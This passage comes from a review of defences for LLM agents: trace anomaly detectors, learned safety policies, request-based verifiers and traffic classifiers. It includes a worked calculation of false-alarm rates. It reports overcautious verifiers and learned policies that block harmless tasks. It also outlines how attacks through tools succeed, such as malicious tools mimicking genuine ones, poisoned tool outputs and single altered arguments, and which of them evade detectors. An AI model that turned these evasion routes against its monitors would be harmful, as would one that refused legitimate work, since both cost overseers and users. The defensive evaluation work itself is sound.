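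The company exercise used a production system that searches software for vulnerabilities in five stages. The company's testers changed a configuration file that the agent would read. In one version, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. In another, the testers replaced an ordinary web address with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 such anomalies (94.3%). It also found 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the exercise, so the results don't show how much work the alarms would create for staff.

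Liu and colleagues argue that predefined rules miss attacks, but their tests compared TraceAegis only with language models, not with a set of rules. The clinic agent has a fixed workflow, so a developer could write a rule that requires the keyword tool to come first, and a handful of such rules might detect some of the unfamiliar sequences. Listing every acceptable pairing of symptom and department would take far more work, so the profile probably has a larger advantage in detecting unacceptable pairings.

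*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) runs rules and other checks on the same recorded traces. The rules are three AgentSpec defaults, which cover deleting files, sending data to a website and opening system files. But the harmful traces involve failures such as an agent gradually changing its role or goal. A low score would show that these rules address different harms, and would reveal little about how well rules written for the tested harms would work.

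TraceAegis examines a trace after the agent has produced it, and any trace it flags needs further investigation. This check can expose a compromised tool before its next use, but it can't recover a payment that has already been sent.

### When abnormal runs are rare

Half of the traces in the clinic test were abnormal, far more than a working clinic would expect. Readers can use the published scores to estimate the results at other rates, but Liu and colleagues don't report this calculation.

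With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal traces. A precision of 96.7% means that it raised about 299 alarms in total, so about 10 were false. The reported accuracy of 96.5% fits a test with 300 harmless traces, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10 in 300, or 3.3%. If q is the share of traces that are abnormal, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

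r × q / (r × q + f × (1 − q))

| Abnormal traces | Real alarms per 100,000 traces | False alarms per 100,000 traces | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test) | 48,150 | 1,667 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 963 | 3,300 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 | 3,330 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3,333 | 0.3% |

If 1 trace in 1,000 is abnormal, about 3% of TraceAegis's alarms are real, because it wrongly flags 33 of every 1,000 harmless traces. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000.

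The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same outside the test. Real patients may describe their symptoms less predictably than the test cases did, which would add false alarms, and real attacks may be harder to spot. Because the test produced only ten false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, which would put the share of alarms that are real between roughly 2% and 5%. The attack rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable figure for deployed agents.

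A check can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would produce about 34 alarms, and a company might pay someone to read them if each real one prevented a large loss. Using the same alarms to block tasks automatically would work poorly, because nearly all the blocked tasks would be legitimate.

A second check can reduce the number of alarms to review. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about one in five of the remaining alarms would be real. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) explores such a combination, using structured checks on traces to reduce the use of language models as auditors. Language models recognise a broader range of suspicious behaviour than structured checks do, but they add cost, delay and false alarms.

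### Policies learned from successful attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from harmful runs, whereas TraceAegis learns from normal ones. After the agent finishes a task, a language model judges the complete trace. If it finds harm, it describes what went wrong, and another step turns the description into a general policy with conditions to look for and a response. The system merges similar policies and groups specific ones under broader ones. Before each new task, it finds up to three relevant policies and adds them, with any broader policies above them, to the agent's prompt.

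Unlike runtime rules, these policies are text that the agent reads and can fail to follow. In one group of tests, DTap, a separate guard could also block a call before it ran.

On AgentDojo, attack success against DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before. The best of four other defences reduced it to 3.7%. AgentDojo favours methods that learn from repetition because it combines a few dozen attacker goals with many user tasks, so a policy learned from one successful attack can apply to many later cases.

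More attacks got through in DTap, where the agents managed customer records, office workflows and code.

| DTap agent | Indirect injection, no defence | Indirect injection, with learned policies | Malicious user, no defence | Malicious user, with learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 86.7% | 21.5% | 96.7% | 22.5% |
| Workflow | 78.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% | 31.2% |
| Code | 89.7% | 26.1% | 95.0% | 24.0% |

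These figures are also for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Kimi K3, which resisted more attacks even without the defence, indirect injection succeeded 2% to 6% of the time under the defence. Le and colleagues also tested attackers who revised their requests after each refusal. These attacks succeeded for 7.8% and 17.8% of the harmful goals, depending on the method, compared with 50% and 98% without a defence. The attacks were jailbreaks by users, so the results don't measure how well the learned policies resist an adaptive attack through a tool.

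The system can learn only after a harmful run, so it doesn't help the first victim of a new attack. A company can reduce this problem by starting with policies drawn from known attacks. Le and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well on attacks that differ substantially from earlier ones.

The judge's mistakes can also spread to later runs. Some legitimate tasks in the benchmark AgentHarm include a step that looks harmful on its own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked some runs of these tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies then blocked similar legitimate runs. When Le and colleagues gave the agent a fixed library of policies learned from harmful tasks, it refused 5.1% of harmless tasks, compared with none before.

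### Comparing actions with the user's request

An attack that nobody has seen before may still conflict with what the user wants. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the user's request as the standard. Before the agent considers any tool, a language model turns the request into a rough plan and a set of limits. For a travel request, the limits might allow only travel services and payments to merchants.

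VIGIL then rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency. The agent proposes several sequences of tool calls without running them. A verifier, also a language model, rejects any sequence that breaks a limit or isn't needed for the request. For example, if the limit allows only payments to merchants, the verifier would reject a transfer to a private individual. If it rejects every sequence, the agent goes back and tries others.

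Unlike most of the systems above, VIGIL was designed for attacks through tools. Lin and colleagues tested it on 959 cases with malicious descriptions, results and error messages. It reduced the attack success rate from 73.8% to 8.1% with Qwen3-max, and from 58.9% to 12.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the verifier, 45.1% of the attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded, so rewriting descriptions wasn't enough by itself.

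More than half of the remaining successful attacks were of one type, in which a malicious tool's description advertises a more attractive version of a genuine tool. These attacks worked in 24.0% of cases with Qwen3-max and 38.0% with Gemini. The user's request is little help in detecting them, because the malicious tool appears to do exactly what the user asked for. Checking who supplied the tool would be more useful than reading the request more closely.

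VIGIL only slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks that Qwen3-max completed, from 79.6% to 74.5%. With Gemini, the share fell from 65.3% to 40.8%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to an overcautious verifier. Under attack, Qwen3-max completed the user's task safely in only 27.5% of cases with VIGIL, compared with 16.0% without a defence.

### Legitimate work that is new

Each of these checks must handle acceptable actions that an agent takes for the first time. If the clinic opens a sleep department, the first correct referral there uses a sequence of tools that no earlier trace contains, so TraceAegis flags it. The clinic can add the new traces to the profile, but someone must first confirm that they are normal, because an attack added by mistake would then count as normal behaviour.

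| Check | Treatment of new but legitimate work | Measured effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Allows it if the records and conditions permit | 5 of 295 safe traces blocked |
| FORGE, rules on each action's origin | Applies the fixed policy, whatever the task | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| TraceAegis | Flags any unfamiliar sequence of tools | About 10 of 300 clinic traces flagged |
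| Self-Evolving Defense | Allows it unless it resembles a past failure | 5.1% of harmless AgentHarm tasks refused |
| VIGIL | Allows it if it follows from the request | Tasks completed fell by 5 to 24 percentage points |

The results in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. VIGIL seems best suited to unusual requests because it doesn't need an earlier example. It has trouble when the right next step becomes clear only during the work. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that limits fixed at the start may not suit open-ended tasks whose subgoals come from retrieved data.

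*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) handles new behaviour by passing uncertain actions through further checks. A classifier trained on harmless and malicious runs first examines the order of calls and where their arguments came from. If the result is uncertain, the software checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appear on a list taken from earlier harmless runs. If the action is still uncertain, a language model compares it with the user's request.

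For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file contains an account number the agent has never used. The classifier gives an uncertain result because the number came from an untrusted file, and the number isn't on the list. The language model can still allow the payment, because the user asked for it and the number appears as ordinary billing information. In a benchmark that Sequeira and colleagues built, this design allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. They acknowledge that the design won't reliably catch a forged invoice that looks genuine.

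Tests can overstate how well a detector handles new tasks if the same tasks appear in training and testing. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded sessions and split the data in two ways. When sessions from the same task could appear on both sides, a detector that used only tool names and simple measurements had an AUC of 0.898. When every test task was new, the AUC fell to 0.640, because the detector had largely learned which tools belonged to which tasks.

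Detectors that also read the arguments and responses did much better on new tasks, with AUCs of up to 0.975, but they still wrongly flagged between 7% and 19% of harmless sessions. In one test, such a detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both the inputs and the outputs of tools, but only 21 of 57 (37%) that changed just an input. One altered account number or file path can look much like normal variation. Changing an argument was also the most successful type of attack in MCPTox.
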